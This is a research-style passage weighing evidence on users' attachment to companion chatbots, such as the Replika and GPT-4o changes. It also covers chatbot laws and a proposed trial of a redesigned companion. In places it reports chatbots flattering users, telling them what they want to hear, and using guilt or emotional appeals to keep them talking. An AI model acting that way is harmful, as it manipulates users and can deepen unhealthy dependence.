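Everything above about ChatGPT is open to the objection that it is plain only on the surface. Here is how its cues compare with Replika's:

| Cue | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Face or body | An avatar the user can customise | None, unless the user makes a portrait |
| Personal name | Chosen by the user | None, unless the user chooses one |
| Voice | Voice calls | Optional spoken conversation |
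| Wording | "I", sympathy, personal replies | "I", sympathy, personal replies |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Yes | Yes, with limits |
| Sold as | A companion | An assistant |

The products differ in appearance and branding but hardly at all in wording. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people with general-purpose chatbots as companions, lists the use of "I" and the simulation of inner states among the features that draw people into social relationships with these systems. It also notes that OpenAI described GPT-4o, the model many forum members loved, as "overly flattering or agreeable". When OpenAI put a new model behind the same plain interface, one member found it "kinda heartless in comparison", so this user must have been attached to something in the replies.

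The objection is correct. People who love ChatGPT are evidence that attachment doesn't require a supplied face or name, or companion branding. It may still require humanlike language, and the complaints about the new model suggest that such language matters a good deal. The coldest chatbots in the British trial come closer to testing this, and people became less attached to them.

How much the objection matters depends on the redesign. Mia's safety team plans to remove a name, a face and one effusive greeting, and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. The new version would be fairly similar to ChatGPT, so the team should expect some users to become attached to it. If the team also rewrote every reply to be terse and impersonal, the Reddit accounts of romantic attachment would provide very little evidence about how users would respond.

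### Moving from one product to another

Some people move their companions between products. Lee and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments, mostly from the same Reddit forum, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. They found that when an update changed a companion's behaviour, some people rewrote its instructions and others rebuilt it on another company's platform. Users can paste saved instructions and old conversations into a rival chatbot and get something similar. In these cases the bond relocated to another product, though the first company would have seen only a lost customer.

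Nobody knows how often users lose their attachment to a chatbot after an update. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found platform switching in 2.9% of posts, but most posts don't discuss the subject, and a user who switched might have done so for a better price. Lee and colleagues surveyed only people who had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months. People who lost interest in the chatbot after an update and gradually stopped using it had little reason to respond.

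Many people who are attached to ChatGPT say they started using it for a practical task, so they probably didn't transfer their attachment from a companion app. Their experience shows that people can become attached to general-purpose chatbots, and so Mia's users could move their attachment to one, but it doesn't show that making Mia plainer would cause them to. To find out, researchers would have to ask Mia's users, before and after the redesign, about every chatbot they use, what they do with it and how they feel about it, since someone who has moved to ChatGPT may call it a work tool.

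## What happened when companies made existing chatbots colder

Some companies have made chatbots colder after people had become attached to them. In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of the relationships people had formed with ChatGPT. Researchers have studied both changes as natural experiments, comparing what users wrote before and after each one. Many users grieved, but nobody has shown that either change left them less dependent.

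In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with cold chatbots had never used a warmer version, so its results apply better to launching a cold chatbot than to making an existing one colder. The first policy could work well even if the second went badly.

These companies also changed different things from the ones Mia's safety team wants to change:

| Change | What users lost | What stayed |
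|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play | The companion's name, avatar and ordinary conversation |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | GPT-4o's way of replying | The interface and any name the user had chosen |
| Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023 | The whole service | Only what users had copied |
| Mia's planned redesign | Its name, face and effusive greeting | Its other replies, its memory and its constant availability |

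Replika and OpenAI changed how a chatbot behaved but kept its name, which is nearly the reverse of Mia's redesign. The grief that followed suggests that a familiar name and face can't preserve a bond when the behaviour changes. The team can't infer from this how users would feel if the behaviour stayed the same and the name and face were removed.

### Replika changes the subject

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had reciprocated sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, and users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links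 to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and their share stayed high for nearly a month. The sixfold rise exaggerates the change in mood because people were posting more overall, and positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. As a share of all posts, negative ones rose from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update that June, so the February change very probably caused this one.

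Anger at losing a paid feature could explain some of these posts, since a lifetime subscription cost $299.99 and customers could want a refund without feeling grief. A survey by De Freitas and colleagues helps separate disappointment from grief. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing several things. Users expected to be as disappointed about losing their favourite app as about losing their Replika (both scored 75 out of 100), but they expected to mourn the Replika more than the app. The Replika scored 64 for mourning, and only a pet scored higher, at 75. These users came from Replika's official communities and were predicting their feelings, so the scores may overstate how much a typical user would grieve.

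De Freitas and colleagues think people mourn because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual. They draw on research in which relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases found changes in morality or personality more disruptive than memory loss. On this account, a companion that suddenly turned cold would also seem like someone else. An added feature could have the same effect if it weakened the relationship.

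Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, adds that shared history can turn an ordinary product feature into a sign by which a user recognises a particular companion. If so, Mia's team can't predict from a list of cues which deletion will hurt. The greeting "I feel so much better now you're here" may have been why one user opened the app every night, even if another never noticed it. Ru's theory still needs testing, but one incident fits it. When the companion app Chai limited visible chat history to the last 14 days, users objected that they liked to revisit old conversations and pick them up again.

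The Replika change was also a rejection. De Freitas and colleagues compare it to a divorce, in which an intimate partner may suddenly reject someone. Being greeted with "Welcome back" isn't a rejection, so Mia's users might be less upset than Replika's were.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI took GPT-4o away twice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives the dates:

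| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Withdrew an update that had made it too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o |
| Later in August 2025 | Restored GPT-4o after protests |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would retire |
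| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |

The first removal of GPT-4o lasted only days. According to Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could keep the model and that the company would "watch usage" while deciding how long to offer it. One user, Jane, was relieved but still feared future changes.

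The protest gathered under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, for instance by calling it a friend, and 13% described practical dependence, such as relying on it for a creative business. About 6% did both. One user with a companion called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

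Many people also objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 52%. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that removing the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. Part of the link between lost choice and rights is almost true by definition, since complaining of a lost choice is close to claiming a right to choose. Still, if grief doesn't depend on lost choice, a company that let users decide when to switch might avoid much of their anger but not their sadness.

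Reactions differed between languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts on X from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese sense of self that depends more on relationships. But nearly a third of the English posts were unclassifiable, often because they were memes or in-jokes, which can hide real sadness. Excluding unclassifiable posts narrows the gap to 91% versus 56%. The remaining gap could reflect how people write on X as much as how attached they are.

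Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger. It covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, from the first removal to several weeks after the retirement. About 40% of the posts with interpretable content gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. These were the most common reasons, and a post could give two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
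| The way GPT-4o talked | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |

The campaigners evidently wanted more than the return of a chatbot they saw as a friend. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller related model, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it sorted reasons, not demands, on a sample of 200.

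These figures can't show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to join a campaign to save its predecessor. Many posts also came from the same accounts. The 381 accounts in Lai's sample posted about four times each, and those in Wu's sample about ten times each.

### Whether the new models had less empathy

Protesters often called GPT-4o's successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, including ones about grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, with o4-mini, a reasoning model from the generation in between, and with GPT-5-mini, which belongs to the GPT-5 generation. An AI judge then scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

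| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at noticing danger but somewhat worse at holding back advice they shouldn't give. The contrast was largest in a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

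The empathy result is weaker than the title suggests. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. Scores were near the top of the scale, so there was little room for one model to beat another. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and the study had no human raters to check it against. The study tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the main GPT-5 model, through OpenAI's API, without ChatGPT's saved instructions or anyone's past conversations.

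Even if the scores are right, users could have felt a real change that an empathy scale doesn't measure. For example, a chatbot might answer a complaint about a boss with "That sounds exhausting. Do you want to talk it through?" or with "Not the boss AGAIN. Okay, tell me everything." Both replies are attentive and might score a 9, but someone who had received replies like the second for a year would find the first distant. Users who reported a loss of empathy may have been missing the chatbot's familiar manner. Part of what they missed may also have been flattery, since warmer versions of the model in the British trial were more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear.

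Keeman and Keeman's other explanation is that GPT-4o was less consistent and so produced more of the moving replies that people remember. Its empathy scores did vary slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but they don't report that difference as statistically significant. o4-mini's scores varied even more, yet people didn't become as attached to it. Keeman and Keeman say this is because o4-mini was mainly a tool for developers, so few people had a chance to grow fond of it.

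A redesigned Mia could therefore pass a test of empathy and still seem unfamiliar to the users who know it best. If sympathy and a familiar manner are separable, Mia's team could also remove the chatbot's claims about its own feelings and still have it respond kindly to a user whose father is ill.

### Where the users went

Luka and OpenAI both restored the old version for some users, and some who went back to it reacted intensely. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes a user of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, who tried talking to GPT-5 and by the third exchange no longer wanted to chat. When GPT-4o returned, this person cried and laughed over its long replies. The user had lost interest in the colder chatbot but was as attached as ever to the old one, so someone who saw only the GPT-5 conversations might have wrongly concluded that the attachment was fading.

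Some users rebuilt their companions on other platforms. *"Death" of a Chatbot* quotes one person whose companion had moved from ChatGPT to Kindroid, a companion app, and another who had partly "reincarnated" theirs on Google's Gemini. Many users in the study thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it, so they described an update as something done to a companion they might still rescue.

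When Soulmate shut down, its users had no old version to return to. Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 of them around that time. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, reporting that most found the loss emotionally complex, often described it as a death, and tried to recreate the companion on another platform. How people coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as an idea or a set of data could move it, while those who thought it belonged to one app grieved it as a permanent loss.

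This may explain why Lai found few stories in the #keep4o posts about moving to another chatbot. If Rui exists only in GPT-4o, copying his description into Gemini produces an imitation, and the only way to get him back is to persuade OpenAI. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. But people who have left a model are less likely to post in a campaign to keep it, so the true share who moved could be much higher.

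A company that makes its chatbot colder could therefore lose users to a competitor if they think they can take their companion with them, while users who see the companion as part of the product stay and protest. The company gave Mia a name and a face, which might make it seem more like part of the app, but users could still copy their conversations and ask another chatbot to be Mia.

Two users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* chose to leave their companions, but neither was responding to a colder product. One followed strict rules: no going back to the chat, no "one last message", and no replacement character. The other said a companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They then ended the relationship to avoid "hiding in a digital space". People who did lose interest after an update rarely post about it.

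### Whether dependence later fell

There are no data on whether users were less dependent months after a chatbot turned colder. The studies of forum posts mostly end too soon. Naito's covers two days and Lai's covers nine. De Freitas and colleagues' analysis stops at the end of February 2023, before Luka restored the old Replika. Wu's covers eight months, but it counts posts and doesn't follow individual people. Posting declined gradually after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which could mean campaigners recovered, found a substitute or gave up hope.

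Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Even if new users rely less on GPT-5, that wouldn't show what happened to people who already depended on GPT-4o. OpenAI's quick reversal also ended the first natural experiment before anyone could see a lasting effect.

The broadest study also measures only the immediate reaction. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or closed an AI companion. For 19 cases, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed or severely restricted what sustained the relationship.

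A rise in suicidal expression is serious, and gives any company planning such a change reason to have crisis support ready. But the study can't show how harmful a typical change is. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut users off completely or had provoked a documented negative reaction, which leaves out every update that users accepted quietly. They also measured whole communities. If distressed people who rarely post came to the forum in the week of a change, the average level of suicidal expression would rise even if nobody felt worse than before.

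Grief in the first two weeks doesn't show that a change was wrong. People may also grieve after leaving a relationship that was bad for them, and some who deleted their own companions described real pain. Luka was responding to reports that children could reach sexual content, and GPT-4o did worst of the models at detecting when a teenager was in danger. The distress has to be weighed against the benefits of addressing such problems. But a company can't claim lower dependence as one of those benefits unless it measures dependence later.

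Users can also become less attached to a chatbot without any redesign, so studies of a redesign's effect need a comparison group. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a man named Smith who still talks to his chatbot, Sol, but no longer takes it on dates. He says its encouragement helped him become a better partner to his girlfriend.

A company could create a comparison group by staggering the change. Mia's team could give the plain version to a random half of its existing users in March and to the rest in September. During those six months, it could compare the two groups' distress, contact with friends and use of other chatbots, and keep surveying people who deleted the app.

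### Warnings and endings

Companies may be able to make such a change hurt less by warning users first. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. The warning helped the more attached participants most. It is unclear how far this applies to someone losing a companion of several years.

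OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o, but posting under #keep4o still peaked around the retirement. This may be because the loss was permanent this time and two weeks was enough time to organise a protest. Individual users may still have suffered less than they would have without warning.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* suggests that users can have a harder time when they don't know whether a change is permanent. Those who thought they could get their companion back tended to keep trying. One repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a chatbot, watched it "glitch, and die again", and called the cycle an addiction. People who believed the loss was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. If this is right, restoring an old version comforts users now but also teaches them that the next loss may be reversible if they fight hard enough.

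The same study found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. Users who decide to leave may already be more prepared for the ending than those whose companion changes overnight, so giving a reluctant user the decision might not bring the same closure. The evidence also isn't entirely consistent, because the study's summary table lists repeated attempts to fix the companion as a common response even to endings that users chose.

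From these findings, the researchers drew up four aims for safer endings: give users clear closure, help them return to the rest of their lives, treat role-play as practice for dealing with people, and direct them towards human relationships. Their prototypes show the companion as a cloud, which suggests from the start that it won't last. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending the connection, and later reviews what they have learned. Nobody has yet tested whether people who use such a design grieve less, or whether they soon download another companion.

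The cloud has no human face, but it gently says goodbye, telling the user that the things they practised "leave with you, not with me". A strict rule against humanlike wording would not allow that line, although the goodbyes in the British trial suggest that a courteous farewell is worth keeping.

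## Companion-product safety guidance set against the evidence

Lawmakers have mostly required companion chatbot companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond properly when a user mentions suicide. None of the main laws requires Mia's safety team to delete the chatbot's name or replace its face with an icon. Newer rules also restrict how a chatbot behaves, and experiments support some of those restrictions better than they support rules about how a product looks.

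### What the rules require

| Rules | In force from | Users covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Everyone |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors |
| China's measures on humanlike interaction services | 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors and older people |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Everyone |
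| New York's ban on "unsafe" companion features | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s |
| Companion laws in nine more American states | 2027 | Mostly everyone, with extra duties towards minors |

New York's first AI companion law requires operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they needn't give this opening notice more than once a day. They must also repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Section 1702 doesn't require the notice to deny that the AI has emotions, although descriptions of the law sometimes say it does.

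California requires less for adults. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of SB 243, operators must give a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and at least every three hours it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is similar to California's rule for adults. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless that is already obvious, and the article doesn't require repeated reminders.

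City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of China's measures, which cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 prohibits catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Users must be able to leave easily, and a provider that closes a service must tell them beforehand if it can. The measures do not ban names, faces or the word "I".

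The measures require providers to display a notice that the content comes from an AI when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents both as duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the measures the two-hour reminder applies to everyone.

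New York's second law comes closest to requiring companies to remove humanlike cues, though only for minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it prohibits a dozen kinds of feature. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is human, implying that the two have a relationship, presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinion, making emotional appeals and flattering the user. Mia's greeting, "I feel so much better now you're here," would be hard to defend under this law. A drawn face might be acceptable if nothing else suggested that Mia was a person.

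California also passed a newer law in September 2026. Levy reports that it requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. The bills signed that month also include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

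*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws passed before these two. All 12 require disclosure and a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards, such as points, that keep minors engaged. Washington's law requires providers to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states apply this rule only to minors.

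### Advice and company policies

Virginia has no such law yet, but *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by its legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, recommends one. One of the report's options for lawmakers is the closest match to Mia's redesign. It would require companies to provide a default model that avoids humanlike cues such as personal pronouns and "emulated empathy". Users who wanted a more intimate version could create an account and switch to it. JCOTS also suggests a permanent notice that the chatbot isn't human, a break reminder every two hours, limits on sycophancy and an easy exit.

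*AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a Stanford report published in September 2026, is more cautious about drawing conclusions. It followed a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, and it calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", a view that the British surveys of chatbot use support. Its main design principle is that a companion should help people practise human relationships, not replace them. Workshop participants disagreed about how much intimacy a company should allow adults, and about when protecting them becomes paternalism.

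JCOTS reports that the American Psychological Association recommends specific safeguards for adolescents but warns that age is an imperfect guide to maturity. Two 15-year-olds may react very differently to the same chatbot, depending on their temperament, mental health and how isolated they are. A strict age limit therefore protects some teenagers who don't need it and leaves some vulnerable 18-year-olds unprotected.

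Companies' own limits also apply mostly to minors. According to JCOTS, Google's safeguards are meant to stop its chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion when the user is a minor. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and gives a restricted version to those it thinks are under 18.

Policies for adults are less definite. Anthropic trains Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, but doesn't want people to see it "as more than it is". OpenAI listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, yet JCOTS notes that OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging. These aims are compatible, since a doctor can be warm without encouraging dependence. But the companies publish little that would let outsiders check whether they have achieved both, which is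 partly why JCOTS considers voluntary commitments inadequate.

### Grading the measures

The grades below show how well the evidence supports each measure as a way to reduce attachment, dependence or the harm they cause. A measure with a low grade may still be worth having for other reasons.

| What the measure acts on | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Virginia's option of a default model without personal pronouns | Weak |
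| Non-human reminders | New York's notice every three hours | Weak, especially for repeated reminders |
| Relationship-seeking behaviour and claims of feeling | New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors | Moderate for attachment, weak for wellbeing |
| Pressure not to leave | China's rule against obstructing exit | Good for time spent, untested for attachment |
| Heavy use | Break reminders every two or three hours | Weak |
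| Withdrawal of a product | China's rule on advance notice | Limited for short-term distress, none for later dependence |

Surface cues get a low grade mainly because no trial lasting weeks has removed a chatbot's name and face while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since voice made no significant difference in the OpenAI and MIT trial and ChatGPT's users supply names and portraits themselves. JCOTS links "anthropomorphism-enhancing design" to five of its six kinds of emotional harm, more than any other feature. But that category includes pronouns, simulated emotions, self-disclosure and a stable persona, and JCOTS acknowledges that there is little causal evidence for any of these links.

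Virginia's proposed default has the same problem. A company could satisfy the part about pronouns by editing "I think you should call her" to "Calling her may help", which would probably change very little. Removing emulated empathy would change most replies to someone in distress. Treating the two as one measure gives companies a reason to make the easier edit and claim credit for both.

An opt-in version also lets users choose how much protection they get. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users would become attached to the warm model and 12 to the plain one. If 10 of those 20 switch to the warm model in the first week, and 6 of the other 10 become attached to the plain one, 16 users become attached in total, so the default prevents four attachments instead of eight. The people who switched may be the ones it was meant to help. Adults may reasonably want that choice, but a regulator shouldn't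 judge the measure by the plain model's results when everyone has to use it.

There is little direct evidence for or against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. A label shown before a first conversation slightly reduced closeness among German students, but no trial has tested repeated reminders on people with a long history of using a chatbot. China's version at least appears when a user shows a sign of trouble, rather than on a timer, but that could also be when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most fear a reminder will hurt.

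The best-supported way to reduce attachment is to restrict relationship-seeking behaviour and claims of feeling. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned these behaviours in a British trial and found a 6-point difference in separation distress. The participants were adults, so applying the result to New York's 13-year-olds requires assuming that they would respond similarly. Because attachment peaked at moderate warmth, a rule that removed only the most effusive lines could make a very warm product more attractive.

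JCOTS cites another experiment, in which researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Uncritical affirmation from an AI made later interactions with other people feel more effortful, and participants reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. This is some of the more direct evidence on how a chatbot might displace human relationships. It supports limiting flattery, which a company can do without changing the chatbot's name, face or pronouns.

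Rules against pressuring users to stay are well supported, because experiments have shown that guilt and curiosity keep people talking after they say goodbye. Removing that pressure also takes away nothing users would miss. The rules should cover buttons as well as words, since JCOTS describes screens where the option to continue stands out and the exit is hard to find.

The case for time reminders rests on an association between heavy use and worse outcomes, but nobody has established its cause. Reminders triggered by two hours of continuous use can also miss heavy users. Someone who opens Mia nine times a day for 20 minutes each time uses it for three hours without getting a reminder, while someone who talks to it for one long evening a month gets one. JCOTS also proposes usage summaries at the end of each session and on users' account dashboards. If the dashboard gave daily totals, it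 would at least show the first person's heavy use.

China's requirement of advance notice fits the evidence that a warning can make an ending easier for users, but it applies when a provider stops offering a service. It doesn't clearly cover a change like Replika's in 2023, when the app stayed available but the companion behaved differently. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to losing a product as one of four main hazards, along with the lack of a natural end to the relationship, but presents its causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

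The Chinese rules may already have led to such losses. 杨 (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, reports that the platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended customisable agents, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of people who had died. 杨 describes the suspensions as a response to regulation but doesn't say how users reacted. Researchers could learn a lot by following those users for several months.

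Almost no rules address constant availability or memory. JCOTS suggests that minors' accounts should keep no data between chats by default, and that lawmakers might exempt chatbots that can't resume old conversations. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) reads New York's new law as restricting the use of something a child confided the day before. Memory made little difference in the British trial, so these limits may protect privacy more than they reduce attachment.

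### Honesty and the protection of children

A company can have good reasons to remove a cue that doesn't affect attachment. If its product says "I feel so much better now you're here", the company is making a claim it has no good evidence for in order to make users feel wanted, which is wrong even if they don't become dependent.

The campaign group Public Citizen goes further in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), calling the design of companion products inherently deceptive. If that were right, a label wouldn't be enough, and honesty would require removing the whole persona. But many people who love a chatbot can explain accurately what it is. A drawn face with the name Mia under it doesn't give an informed adult a false belief, any more than a cartoon does. Honesty is therefore a much clearer reason to delete the greeting than to delete the name and face.

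Children are a harder case because they may not distinguish a character from a person as adults do. JCOTS argues that their self-control and judgement are still developing, and that adolescence is when people learn how relationships work. In a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors described by 杨, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. A bad week at school may partly explain the answer, but it is worrying that so many children chose it.

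Some evidence about children supports a remedy other than removing humanlike cues. JCOTS describes a test of 25 chatbots in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companions. Companies would have to improve how their companion chatbots handle emergencies, or keep children off them until they had, because removing a chatbot's face would not fix the problem.

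JCOTS also argues that lawmakers shouldn't wait for conclusive evidence, because companies used uncertainty about social media to delay regulation while children came to harm. This is persuasive for measures that take little away from users, such as removing a false claim from a new product, but less so for abruptly changing a companion that people already love, because that change carries a documented risk.

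### What users could lose

Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun whom 杨 interviewed, talks to an AI speaker every day. It answers patiently when she forgets what it said and asks again. "My children have their own lives and can't always be by my side," she said. A rule that made such a product curt would be a loss to her, and it isn't clear that her children would visit more as a result.

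The size of the lost benefit is uncertain. JCOTS cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety, but the studies were small and lasted only days or weeks. In one study of chatbots built for mental health, users had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three months. 杨 mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 users, which found that AI companions could ease loneliness but that long-term use was associated with more anxiety and depression.

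Isolated people may also not benefit at all. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory studied Character.AI users, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that people often feel lonelier after engaging with AI. The survey by Zhang and colleagues from that research can't establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. An isolated person could be worse off than others and still benefit from the chatbot.

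The British trial suggests that most users would lose little if the product had a plainer manner. Most of the edits to Mia would also preserve what Chen values, because a speaker can answer the same question five times without having a name or claiming to enjoy it. The objection is strongest against rules that would remove kindness or responsiveness, and weak against rules that would only remove invented feelings.

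Vague rules could remove more than lawmakers intend. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old asks about an essay, the reply "The second paragraph is excellent" might be accurate feedback or flattery. The Business Council of New York State had objected to an earlier version of the law in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that its definition covered tutoring, accessibility and customer service tools. The final law applies to AI companions, but a company afraid of being sued may still make a useful tutor bland.

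On this evidence, safety guidance can reasonably recommend that companies disclose at the start that a chatbot is an AI, stop it from claiming feelings or flattering users to keep them using it, have it accept a goodbye, and give notice before withdrawing or substantially changing a companion. It can go further for children. There is much less basis for requiring companies to remove names, faces and pronouns from products for adults, and guidance should recommend that they test such changes first.

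### Testing a redesign

Mia's safety team could run that test on new users, who have no earlier version to miss. The company would randomly assign each person who signs up and consents to one of four versions, varying the surface cues and the behaviour separately:

| | Relationship-seeking behaviour | Plain behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Name and face | Mia, with her drawn face: "I feel so much better now you're here. How did the interview go?" | Mia, with her drawn face: "Welcome back. What would you like to talk about?" |
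| No name, plain icon | An icon: "I feel so much better now you're here. How did the interview go?" | An icon: "Welcome back. What would you like to talk about?" |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the name and face, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the behaviour. If the team changed everything at once, it could learn whether the whole package worked but not whether removing the face had helped. All four versions should have the same memory, quality of advice and crisis support. They also need the same advertisements, since a description outside the product can shape how people treat it.

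Some users will blur these differences by naming the icon or coaxing the plain version into sounding warmer. The team should record how often this happens but keep everyone in their original group, even those who undo the redesign. Excluding them would leave the plain group with people who never much wanted a companion, which would make the redesign look more effective than it was.

The researchers would survey everyone at the start and after one, three and six months, including people who had deleted the app. They would measure:

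- separation distress, and whether users would accept an identical new chatbot without their history;
- reliance, including which decisions users made on the chatbot's advice;
- use of rival products, including general-purpose chatbots used for company;
- human contact, from short diaries of whom users saw or called the day before.

The test needs to run for several months because early reactions can mislead, as they did in the British trial. A two-week test of Mia would capture users' dislike of a plainer product but miss much of what the team wants to know.

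### How many people the test needs

The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that separation distress runs from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30, which is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the study will find a significant result four times in five if the true difference is d. For a difference of 6 points, which was the effect of warmth in the British trial, n = 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 36, or 392 people per group.

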